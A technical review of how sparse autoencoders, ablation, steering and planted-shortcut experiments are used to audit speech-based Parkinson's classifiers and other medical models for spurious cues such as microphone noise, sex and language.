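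Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, adapted the method to a model that detects Parkinson's disease. The model runs a recording through Whisper Small. An attention layer then combines the output from different moments into a single vector x, giving some moments more weight than others, and a small classifier turns x into a diagnosis. The SAE takes x and calculates values for 64 dictionary entries. Its encoder proposes a value for each entry, and a mask between 0 and 1 scales it:

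value = W_e x + b_e

mask = σ(τ · (W_m x + b_m))

f(x) = value × mask, entry by entry.

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ controls how abruptly it moves between the two. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the entries:

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one entry. Suppose the encoder computes initial values of 2.0 and 1.5 for two entries, and their masks are 0.98 and 0.02. Multiplying each value by its mask gives 1.96 and 0.03, so the rebuilt vector contains a lot of the first direction and almost none of the second.

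The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

loss = average of (x̂ − x)² + λ × average of (mask × length of the entry's direction).

The first part penalizes differences between the rebuilt vector and the original, and the second penalizes switching entries on. With only the first part, the SAE could use all 64 entries for every recording, which would probably make them no easier to interpret than the original activations. It would switch every entry off if only the second part applied. Plantinga and colleagues set λ, the weight of the second part, to 0.001. They lowered τ from 1.0 to 0.2 early in training, presumably to make the mask more like an on-off switch. Lowering τ has the opposite effect in the formula as printed, so they probably meant to divide by τ.

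Most SAEs have no separate mask and set negative values to zero. The mask allows negative values, and it gave a better balance between accuracy and sparsity in tests with four settings of λ. SAEs for language models can have many thousands of entries, calculated for every word. Plantinga and colleagues had recordings of only 260 people, so they also made their SAE smaller, with 64 entries calculated once per recording.

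### An audit of a Parkinson's model

The recordings came from the Quebec Parkinson Network and included 208 patients and 52 controls. Patients and controls were close in age, averaging 65.9 and 63.7 years, but 133 of the patients and only 16 of the controls were men. Sex alone would therefore give an AUC of

½ × (133/208 + 36/52) = 0.67.

French was the first language of 73% of patients and 44% of controls. To deal with these differences, Plantinga and colleagues chose a test set of 32 people with equal numbers of patients and controls, men and women, and native French and English speakers. In training they drew equally from male patients, female patients, male controls and female controls. If half of the test set's 16 controls were men, only eight male controls were left for training, and they supplied a quarter of the training samples.

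The model had an F1 of 0.81 on descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture. Because the test set is balanced, a model that relied only on sex or first language should do no better than guessing. This reassurance comes from the choice of test speakers and doesn't depend on examining the model's internal features.

The next task was to find out what the 64 entries represent. With text, a researcher can read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and look for a common theme. This is harder with sound. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, listened to recordings that activated the same entry and found no obvious audible pattern for most entries. Plantinga and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between each entry and 33 known features, including age, sex, language, pitch, pauses and word counts. The table lists the four entries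 they report.

| Entry | Closest known feature | Correlation with that feature | Correlation with the Parkinson's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | harmonics-to-noise ratio | −0.682 | 0.794 |
| 13 | language of the recording | 0.738 | −0.239 |
| 26 | spectral flatness | 0.816 | 0.975 |
| 61 | spectral flux | 0.851 | −0.943 |

Spectral flux measures how much the sound changes over time. Spectral flatness measures how evenly its energy is spread over frequencies, and is high for a hiss and low for a clear tone. The model gives higher Parkinson's scores to recordings that change less and sound noisier in the passages it weights most. Both patterns are consistent with Parkinson's, which can flatten articulation and make the voice breathy. No entry correlates strongly with age or sex. Entry 13 tracks the recording's language but is only weakly related to the prediction, so Plantinga and colleagues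 conclude that the model encodes the language but does not base its score on it.

The association between entry 61 and flux is well supported, although the reported p-value is too small. Plantinga and colleagues report p < 10⁻²⁰ for a test with one recording from each of the 32 speakers. A correlation of 0.85 among 32 people gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ after their correction for 2,112 comparisons.

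Entries 26 and 61 are close to being a single finding. They correlate with the same third quantity at 0.975 and −0.943 over the same recordings, so they must correlate with each other at about −0.85 or more strongly. Each entry is also almost a copy of the model's final score, so comparing either one with a list of acoustic features is much like comparing the score itself with that list, which requires no SAE.

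This near-duplication does make the result for sex more informative. If the model relied heavily on sex, men and women in the balanced test set would get different scores, and entries that follow the score so closely would also correlate with sex. The audit is reasonable evidence against a large effect of sex on the score. It does not rule out a difference in accuracy, since a model can miss more patients of one sex without giving that sex lower scores overall. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) found a large gap in performance between men and women on the mPower data, but could not establish whether biology or the dataset caused it.

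Flux and flatness also seem to explain only part of the result. When Plantinga and colleagues trained classifiers directly on acoustic features, the best had an F1 of only 0.66, even though its features included spectral measures such as flux. They suggest that Whisper is better at finding the relevant moments. A simple test would be to calculate flux and flatness at the moments the model weights most, and give a small classifier only those two numbers. If its F1 came close to 0.81, the explanation would be nearly complete.

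### Breathing or room noise

Plantinga and colleagues found that the model's attention tends to be high where the sound has little energy, such as in pauses and weak or breathy speech. They cite research that found signs of Parkinson's disease in pauses for breath. But room and microphone noise are also easiest to detect in quiet passages, and that noise affects all three acoustic features in the table. Steady hiss raises spectral flatness and lowers the harmonics-to-noise ratio. Flux depends on recording volume unless the software corrects for it.

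The 33 features cannot separate these explanations because they include no estimate of background noise, no recording volume and no session date. If the patients' recordings contained slightly more hiss than the controls', an entry that responded to hiss would appear in this audit as spectral flatness, and a reader would mistake it for breathiness. Plantinga and colleagues also do not report a silence test like the one Jouaiti and Ma ran on five other collections.

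The artifact is probably small or absent. Everyone was recorded in the same way, in a quiet room with a headset microphone close to the mouth. Plantinga and colleagues also added background noise at random levels and removed a few random frequencies in 90% of training batches. The added noise was at most 15 decibels weaker than the speech, so it would usually have drowned out the faint room noise and made that noise a poor cue.

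However, added noise would also have covered quiet breathing, so it weakens the case for both explanations. Weak or breathy speech is louder than breath itself, which makes it a better candidate. A direct test would be to replace the pauses in each recording with room noise from another participant's session. If the scores hardly changed, the model would not depend on the sound of the pauses.

Plantinga and colleagues also offer support from brain scans. Both spectral flux and entry 61 correlated with the volume of the putamen, a region involved in controlling movement, but not with the volumes of three neighboring regions. However, a recording artifact could also correlate with putamen volume without affecting it. If patients have smaller putamens on average, anything that separates patients from controls will correlate with putamen volume in a group that contains both. A correlation among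 patients only, adjusted for age, sex and head size, would be much stronger evidence.

Other audits check even fewer alternative explanations. Su and Sun (2026), in *Label-Free Parkinson's Disease Screening from Face and Voice through Mechanistic Interpretability*, slowed down healthy people's speech or added breathy noise to it, and measured the average change in HuBERT's activations. They then scored other speakers by how far their activations lay in the same direction. On 20 patients and 137 controls in online videos, the AUC was 0.765. No patient's recording was used to calculate the direction, so the method could not learn a shortcut from the patients, but it could still respond to one, because a direction made partly by adding noise may give high scores to noisy recordings. Su and Sun checked their scores against the size of the face in the picture, video length and frame rate, but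 not against any property of the sound recording.

### Why a missing correlation does not prove absence

An audit that finds no entry for age may have missed one, or age may be present in another form. Plantinga and colleagues acknowledge that a confounder could be spread over several entries. Suppose ten entries are unrelated to each other and each has a correlation of only 0.3 with age. None would stand out in a table. But the best weighted sum of all ten would have a correlation with age of

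√(10 × 0.3²) = 0.95.

A classifier that uses all the entries could then estimate age almost perfectly. An auditor could check for this by training a probe for age on all 64 entries together, or on the original vector x.

The threshold for a strong correlation also matters. Plantinga and colleagues list pauses among the features without one, although the ratio of speech to silence had a correlation of 0.41 with its closest entry. They give no figures for age or sex, whose correlations could be similar. With 32 speakers, even a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.35. Correcting for 2,112 comparisons protects against false discoveries but makes a real confounder easier to miss, because a correlation then has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

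Some information has no entry in an SAE because it is the default in the training data. Pluth and colleagues trained SAEs on about 1.1 million voice vectors from customer service calls, most of them in English. In one SAE with 200 entries, a single entry identified Spanish with a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 95.5%, but none of their SAEs had an entry for English. If most recordings in a clinical dataset come from one microphone, an SAE might have an entry for the rare microphone and none for the common one.

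The size of the dictionary also changes what an auditor finds. With 300 entries instead of 200, the Spanish entry split into one for men and one for women. In the larger dictionaries, the best single entry mostly had a recall of around 70%, though the voice vectors contained the same information about language.

Finally, an SAE may reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from features they had chosen. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features.

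### How stable and specific the entries are

If an entry reflects something real in the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should learn it too. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *AudioSAE*. They trained SAEs with 6,144 entries on every layer of HuBERT and of Whisper Small, the speech model in the Parkinson's study, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. They counted an entry as stable if the second SAE had an entry active on nearly the same audio.

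The share of stable entries exceeds half only in the later layers, although they write in their summary that more than half of the entries are stable. In HuBERT, 70% of entries were stable at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12, compared with 29% at layer 4 and 7% at layer 1. Unstable entries in early layers are a problem for audits of recording artifacts, since Kopar and colleagues found that added noise had the largest effect on a classifier that used a first layer. Plantinga and colleagues do not report whether entries like 13 or 61 reappear when they retrain their SAE.

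Aparin and colleagues also measured how many entries carry a given piece of information. For simple distinctions, such as male or female and clean or noisy speech, the 10 to 150 most useful entries identified the category nearly as well as all 6,144 did. An audit that included a measure of noise would therefore have a fair chance of finding entries related to it. Laughter and whispering each had their own entry, but breathing did not, which would make it harder to tell breath from room noise in a Parkinson's model.

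Erasing information requires removing many more entries than are needed to find it. Making accents unrecognizable required removing about 2,000 entries, a third of the dictionary. The paper's summary gives a lower figure for erasing a concept, 19% to 27%, but this comes from an experiment on vowels in recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. Removing 19% of the entries almost erased the letter A, and the other vowels remained recognizable until more than 27% were removed. An auditor who removes only the entry most closely related to accent would therefore leave most of the information about accent in place.

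In the Parkinson's study, replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction of it lowered F1 by less than 2 points, so the 64 entries together preserve almost everything the classifier needs. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each entry stands for one thing. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026), Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues found the two properties to be nearly unrelated in seven audio models. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use sparse features to predict one layer's activations from the previous layer's. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variation in the next layer, yet in one version of Whisper, none of the connections between layers belonged to a single class of sound. Across all the layer pairs they tested, the correlation between prediction accuracy and having one clear meaning was only 0.123.

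They also found that when the audio was degraded, the same Whisper model's overall vectors kept pointing in roughly the same direction, but the sparse features its classifier needed were no longer active. Its score fell more than any other model's. An audit done on clean recordings may therefore not describe how the model works in a noisy clinic.

### Changing a feature to see whether the prediction changes

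None of these measurements tests whether the model uses a feature. An SAE makes such a test possible, because it expresses the activations as a sum. To ablate entry j, the investigator subtracts its contribution:

x′ = x − f_j(x) × (direction of entry j).

Running x′ through the rest of the model gives a new prediction, and the change in the prediction is that entry's effect on that recording. In steering, the investigator instead adds some amount of the direction, as if the feature were stronger.

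Plantinga and colleagues report no ablation of single entries, although with 64 entries and a small classifier it would take little computing time. Entry 13 is the obvious one to start with. Its weak correlation with the prediction does not rule out an effect of language, because another entry could offset it. Entries 26 and 61 would have to be removed together, because they are so similar that removing only one would probably not change the ranking of speakers.

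Steering can change what a speech model does. Whisper sometimes detects speech in audio that contains none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 entries that best predicted this error and shifted them in the opposite direction. The share of non-speech recordings in which Whisper detected speech fell from 37% to 11%, while the error rate in transcribing real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. When they made the shift three times as large, Whisper got 98.4% of words wrong. A large effect from strong steering may therefore only show that the intervention damaged the model.

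In other cases, steering changes the activations but hardly affects the output. In one layer of wav2vec 2.0, Bourrel and colleagues shifted the activations for men's recordings toward the female side, along the direction a probe used to tell women from men. A probe on the next layer classified 8.09% of these recordings as female before the shift and 99.87% after it. The word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%, and the shift had almost disappeared by the last layer. An investigator who checked only the next layer would have wrongly concluded that the intervention changed the speaker's apparent sex throughout the model.

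The most instructive case for clinical audits involves text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for race in two versions of Google's language model Gemma 2. They trained a probe on SAE entries to predict whether the patient in a hospital discharge note was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but a single entry predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The entry was active on the words "African American" and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

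They then steered the models with this entry and asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering with entries for white patients lowered it by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' written explanations never mentioned race, so reading them would not have revealed the association found with the SAE.

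Ablation worked well on a simple task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients it invented were Black. That share fell to 46% when they ablated the entry, and to 64% when they instead told the model to avoid stereotypes. On more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from a hospital note, ablating seven to nine entries related to race changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%.

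The models do use race when they assess real notes, although that last result alone would suggest otherwise. When Ahsan and Wallace wrote a race into otherwise identical notes, the models' answers changed significantly in every task. The information about race must have reached the answer by some route other than the ablated entries, perhaps mixed in with medical concepts. A small effect of ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use an attribute, and changing the input is a better test where possible. With voice, an investigator can add noise to a recording or change its volume, but cannot make a speaker 20 years older and leave everything else the same.

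In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) report a better result from removing unwanted entries during training. Their models predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital, using 49,832 discharge notes. A language model read the passages that activated each SAE entry and marked the entries that reflected templates, separators and other features of the paperwork. Subtracting all the marked entries while training the rest of the network improved predictions compared with ordinary training. Mu and Chen also developed a quick estimate of each entry's effect on a prediction. In 30 notes, it ranked the entries much as actual ablation did (a correlation of 0.976).

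Voice researchers would struggle to copy this approach. Mu and Chen trained their SAEs on 200,000 notes, and a language model can recognize a page separator in text. When Aparin and colleagues used software to describe the sounds that activated an entry, its descriptions of speech were general. For example, it described an entry for the syllable "ba" as a man speaking. Removing unwanted entries can also leave related information in the model. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites evidence that directions linked to a bias can persist after researchers try to remove them.

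### Testing use by retraining the model

ShorT, a method from Brown and colleagues, retrains the model many times with different amounts of information about an attribute and checks whether the model's unfairness changes too, so it doesn't require finding the right entry. They demonstrated it on the detection of effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest x-rays, with age as the attribute.

The researchers gave the network a second output that estimates age. During training, they either rewarded or penalized the shared layers for helping this output, using 25 strengths and five random starts for each, which produced 125 models. They then froze each model and measured how accurately a probe could estimate age from it, and how much its rates of correct and false alarms varied with the patient's age. If models that encode age more strongly are also consistently less fair, the encoded age is affecting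 the diagnoses.

To check that the method works, they ran it on three versions of the training data.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between the probe's error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | approximately matched | 0.116 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut. The correlation was strongest where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, and absent where they had removed that link.

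The same experiment shows that a probe's results alone may not be enough to tell a model trained on biased data from one trained on balanced data. Brown and colleagues picked out models from which a probe could estimate age equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age among the models trained on balanced data, compared with 47% among those trained on biased data.

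The method can also suggest that a model does not rely on a suspected shortcut. A model for diagnosing skin conditions encoded age strongly and missed more cases of acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But changing how much age the model encoded had no significant effect on fairness (a correlation of −0.177, P = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that something else caused the unfairness, such as acne looking different in older people. The evidence for this is not very strong, since −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the x-ray data.

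Yeh and colleagues did something similar for voice by penalizing their depression model for encoding speaker identity. But they tried only one version of the penalty, and a single comparison cannot show whether performance changes steadily with the amount of speaker information the model encodes.

The full method would be hard to apply to voice. Brown and colleagues warn that it can mislead if there are too few test data to measure fairness reliably. They had 17,723 test images for effusion, while the balanced Parkinson's test set has 16 patients, far too few to show how the model's errors change with age. The method also needs the attribute recorded for every person, so it cannot test for an unrecorded microphone or site. Because it compares many retrained models, it shows whether a way of training on a given dataset tends to produce a shortcut, but not how strongly one finished model depends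 on it.

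## Experiments that plant a known shortcut and score the audit

Nobody knows every cue in a real clinical dataset, so nobody can count the ones an audit misses. Low and colleagues found one bias in their recordings with the help of SHAP and another with a separate check, but they could have missed a third. The Parkinson's model that Plantinga and colleagues audited may have relied on age even though no SAE entry correlated strongly with it. Further analysis of the same data may not help, because a purely statistical analysis can miss spurious associations in voice datasets, as Little points out.

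Researchers can test an audit by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to the training data of one group, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then audit the model. They also audit models without the shortcut. The share of planted shortcuts that the audit finds is its detection rate, and the share of shortcut-free models in which it reports one is its false-alarm rate.

### Tags, stripes and blur in images

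Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on images in 2022, before SAEs were used on large models, but few later studies test explanations as thoroughly. They trained networks to estimate bone age from children's hand x-rays, grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and recognize ten dog breeds. In each task, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

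To check that a network relied on the signal, they took images that it did not assign to that class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class. A network qualified as a shortcut model only if more than 85% switched, and as a clean model only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation. Four methods produce saliency maps. A fifth, TCAV, is closer to an internal feature audit. The investigator collects example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to find the matching direction in the network's activations. TCAV then measures how strongly a class's score responds to a change in that direction. The last method ranks the training images by their influence on the result for one test image.

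The table gives the similarity between saliency maps for the bone age task, as a range across the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map and the signal's true location | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Clean model's map and the signal's true location | 0.46–0.61 | not reported |
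| Shortcut and clean models, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Shortcut and clean models, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

When an investigator already suspects the tag and looks at images that contain it, the maps highlight it fairly well, but they do not locate the blur. The second row shows the risk of false alarms, since the maps also partly highlight the tag for a model that ignores it. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in every row of the tag column, so it was the best method at highlighting a tag that the model used and also the most likely to highlight one that the model ignored. Earlier research had found that maps of this type hardly depend on a network's upper layers.

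The last row represents an investigator who doesn't know about the signal and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The tag scores only partly support this. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was weak (0.35 to 0.39), so the maps differed. But someone auditing a single model has no clean version to compare it with, and could not infer from an odd-looking map of a wrist that the model relies on a hospital tag absent from the image.

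TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms for clean models. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. Blur is the signal most like a microphone artifact, because it changes picture quality without adding an object. When the researchers tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for shortcut and clean models did not differ significantly.

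They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Only people who received the warning and saw TCAV results leaned against the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2.

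In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, unwarned people who saw saliency maps or TCAV results gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the shortcut model a 3, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The explanations therefore made people somewhat more doubtful of the shortcut model, but not enough to reject it. The paper's conclusion that no explanation worked without a warning is slightly too strong.

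### Later attempts to name an unknown shortcut

Newer methods can sometimes name a shortcut that nobody suspected. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on image vectors from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space. They started each class's weights at the vector for its name, then looked for unrelated words that the weights had moved toward during training. The weights for "fire truck" had moved toward "firemen". To confirm that this was a shortcut, they generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognized the peafowl in all of the pictures without firemen but in only 5.3% of those with firemen, and it labeled 93.4% of the latter "fire truck".

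Their candidate words come from the dataset's text or from automatic image captions. This works for things visible in an image, such as firemen, but a caption of a recording is unlikely to mention slightly weaker sound above 4 kHz.

Other recent methods still rely on prior knowledge of the shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) sorts saliency maps into recurring patterns with the help of a second model trained to predict the suspected attribute. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes AI agents that inspect SAE features from chest x-rays, in a dataset where every patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest drain. The agents' instructions mention the drain, so the experiment tests whether they can recognize a known shortcut.

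### Five pairs of everyday sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran the closest experiment in audio, reported in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They used AudioSet Strong, a collection of sound clips with labels for when each sound occurs, and chose applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids as target sounds. They paired each target with a sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause.

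Bolaños and colleagues built two datasets for each pair, a spurious version and a clean version, with 500 clips per class. The two versions differ only in the clips of the target, which all contain the accompanying sound in the spurious version and never contain it in the clean one. The other four classes use the same clips in both. They trained one classifier on each of the ten datasets, using a fixed audio network with a small trainable network on top.

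The researchers took the classifier trained on spurious data and tested it on target clips with and without the accompanying sound. They counted the shortcut as learned if the classifier performed significantly better with the sound. They measured performance by what they call "recall", which is the average of the recall for the target and the recall for all other clips combined.

Their audit uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It divides a clip into 100-millisecond segments, silences different combinations of them or replaces them with noise, and estimates how much each segment affects the output. It then keeps the most important tenth of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio-language models write captions describing the sounds that remain. A language model reads the captions for 30 clips per class and extracts up to five recurring concepts that set the class apart. The audit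 reports a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

| Target and accompanying sound | Trained on spurious data: with / without the sound | Trained on clean data: with / without the sound | Shortcut learned? | What the audit reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | yes | "laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | yes | "male speech" |
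| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | yes | "speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | yes | "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | no | nothing about a clock |

The classifiers learned four shortcuts, and the audit clearly named three. The audit described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", but a person could identify it by listening to the clips. The audit did not report a clock for the dog classifier, or any of the accompanying sounds for the five classifiers trained on clean data.

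The test for a learned shortcut compares target clips that contain the accompanying sound with different recordings that don't, so one set may be easier to classify. Classifiers trained on clean data help estimate this effect because they had no chance to learn the shortcut. The clean bird classifier also did better on clips with wind, by 0.083, which could account for nearly half of the 0.176 difference in the classifier trained on spurious data. Subtracting the clean classifier's difference leaves about 0.09 for wind, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three learned shortcuts. Wind may have been harder to name partly because the classifier relied on it less.

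The results also depended on the choice of captioning models. One of the six, Audio Flamingo Next, produced the expected concept for all ten classifiers, including "wind", but the audit discarded "wind" because it required three models to agree. Bolaños and colleagues defend this rule, arguing that an auditor cannot know in advance which model to trust.

Their claim of no false alarms is also narrow. For the clean applause classifier, the audit reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" alongside "applause". Many of the clips contained crowds or music, and cutting music into short pieces can make it sound like a beep. The researchers knew that none of these sounds was the planted cue. An auditor who didn't know the cue might have spent days looking for a beep, or might have correctly suspected a natural shortcut involving crowds.

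The sample is small. The detection rate was three out of four (75%), with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. The audit raised no false alarms in six classifiers, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 46%.

### Cues that run through a whole recording

Laughter and speech occur at particular moments, but electrical hum or a microphone's frequency response affects a whole recording. If an auditor silences a tenth of a recording, the classifier can still detect the hum in the rest, so no segment looks especially important. The captioning models would then describe whatever speech was in the segments that the audit kept. The audit described wind less clearly than any other cue, and wind can last for a whole clip, but a single case is weak evidence.

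Models do learn such continuous cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) planted them in data for detecting synthetic speech. They altered whole files from only one class, genuine or synthetic, in both the training and test data. Then they reversed the cue in the test data by altering only the other class. They tested an older statistical model and AASIST, a neural network.

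The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Random guessing would score 50%. Where two figures appear, the first comes from altering genuine speech in training and the second from altering synthetic speech.

| Model | Alteration | Both classes altered | Same cue in training and test | Cue reversed in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
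| Statistical | MP3 compression | 12.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 97.9% |
| Statistical | added noise | 23.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| Statistical | μ-law coding | 8.7% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 78.8% / 82.0% |
| AASIST | MP3 compression | 3.1% | 0.9% / 0.5% | 36.0% / 36.0% |
| AASIST | added noise | 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 100.0% |
| AASIST | μ-law coding | 1.9% | 2.0% / 1.6% | 2.3% / 1.6% |
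| AASIST | non-speech blanked out | 1.6% | 1.3% / 0.6% | 1.9% / 27.1% |

An error rate near 100% means the model followed the cue and got almost every recording wrong. AASIST ignored μ-law coding, an older way of compressing telephone speech, while the statistical model relied on it. AASIST learned the blanked-out silence when the researchers planted it in synthetic speech, but hardly learned it when they planted it in genuine speech. Researchers therefore have to check that each model uses the planted cue. Sahidullah and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so their experiment shows how to plant continuous cues but does not score an audit of internal features.

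### Sparse autoencoders and spurious features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require a list of suspected shortcuts, but the evidence that they can find shortcuts is mixed and comes mostly from language models.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained to recognize 113 properties of text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Some classifiers used a language model's activations directly, and others used SAE entries. If SAE entries correspond to real concepts, classifiers that use them should handle unfamiliar data better. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translated sentences, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better overall than the SAE classifiers.

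Shortcuts were not the main reason for the drop in AUC on the altered data. The researchers asked a language model to pick out entries that looked spurious in three tasks. Removing these entries raised the AUC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the drop. A bigger problem was that entries were narrower than their descriptions. An entry for "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. An entry in a voice model that seems to represent breathiness could similarly fail with another microphone.

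In the same study, an SAE did expose a shortcut that nobody had planted. One dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT, and a single SAE feature that responded mainly to periods separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. They then applied logistic regression to 2.8 million pieces of other text, and it also responded most to punctuation. This weakens the case for SAEs, but the researchers already knew about the shortcut when they ran this simpler check.

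Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the negative results concern concepts specified in advance. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts and suggest using them to look for spurious correlations in health models. The distinction is a good one, and an audit of a voice model does need to discover unknown concepts. But their main examples are finding what makes headlines popular and what a language model represents while writing a poem. We can't tell from these successes how much SAEs miss, because nobody has a complete list of what there was to find in either case.

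*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a standard SAE benchmark that uses a known spurious correlation. Researchers train a classifier to predict, for example, a person's profession from data in which profession is linked to gender. They then set the SAE entries for gender to zero and measure accuracy on balanced data. Because the researchers already know that gender is the shortcut, the benchmark measures how cleanly an SAE can remove a shortcut but doesn't test whether it can find one.

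Auditors who search an SAE for unknown shortcuts will also find many false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that, among thousands of entries, many will appear to correlate with any variable by chance. The audio SAEs of Aparin and colleagues have 6,144 entries per layer. Testing each one against a diagnosis at the usual 5% level would produce about 307 false positives if none were related to it.

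Even an entry that matches a true feature may be useless for detecting it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and looked for entries pointing in nearly the same direction as a feature. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the matching entries never became active when the feature was present, compared with up to 77% in a degraded one. Korznikov and colleagues report that baselines with frozen components did as well as fully trained SAEs on standard tests with real language models. A fair experiment should therefore include such a baseline and use ablation to check whether a suspicious entry affects the prediction.

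### A test for clinical voice models

As of December 2026, searches of preprints and PubMed turn up no study that planted a shortcut in a clinical voice model and scored an internal feature audit against it. Researchers have done parts of this separately. Amiri and Kodrasi planted background noise in Parkinson's recordings and measured its effect on accuracy, but they did not audit the models. Plantinga and colleagues audited a Parkinson's model without planting anything, and Jouaiti and Ma looked for cues already in the recordings.

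An experiment that combines these parts could start with patients and controls recorded in the same room. The most realistic way to plant a microphone cue would be to record everyone on two microphones at once, then use the recordings from microphone A for 90% of the patients and 10% of the controls, and those from microphone B for the rest. Alternatively, the team could add a faint hum or a click to one group's recordings, or plant an age shortcut by selecting older patients and younger controls from a larger dataset.

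The planted cue should correlate strongly but not perfectly with the diagnosis. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these men could represent "doctor" or "male", and there is no way to tell which from those data. Similarly, if every patient's recording had a hum and no control's did, an SAE entry for the hum would look the same as one for the disease.

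The experiment needs three groups of models:

| Models | Cue in the training recordings | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90% of patients, 10% of controls | relies on the cue |
| Decoy | 50% of patients, 50% of controls | no planted shortcut |
| Untouched | none | no planted shortcut |

The decoy models matter most for an internal feature audit. They may encode the hum clearly because it varies between recordings, but it doesn't help them predict the diagnosis. An auditor who relies on probes alone could easily raise a false alarm. In half of the planted models, the team should add the cue to recordings of controls instead of patients, since AASIST's behavior depended on which class carried it.

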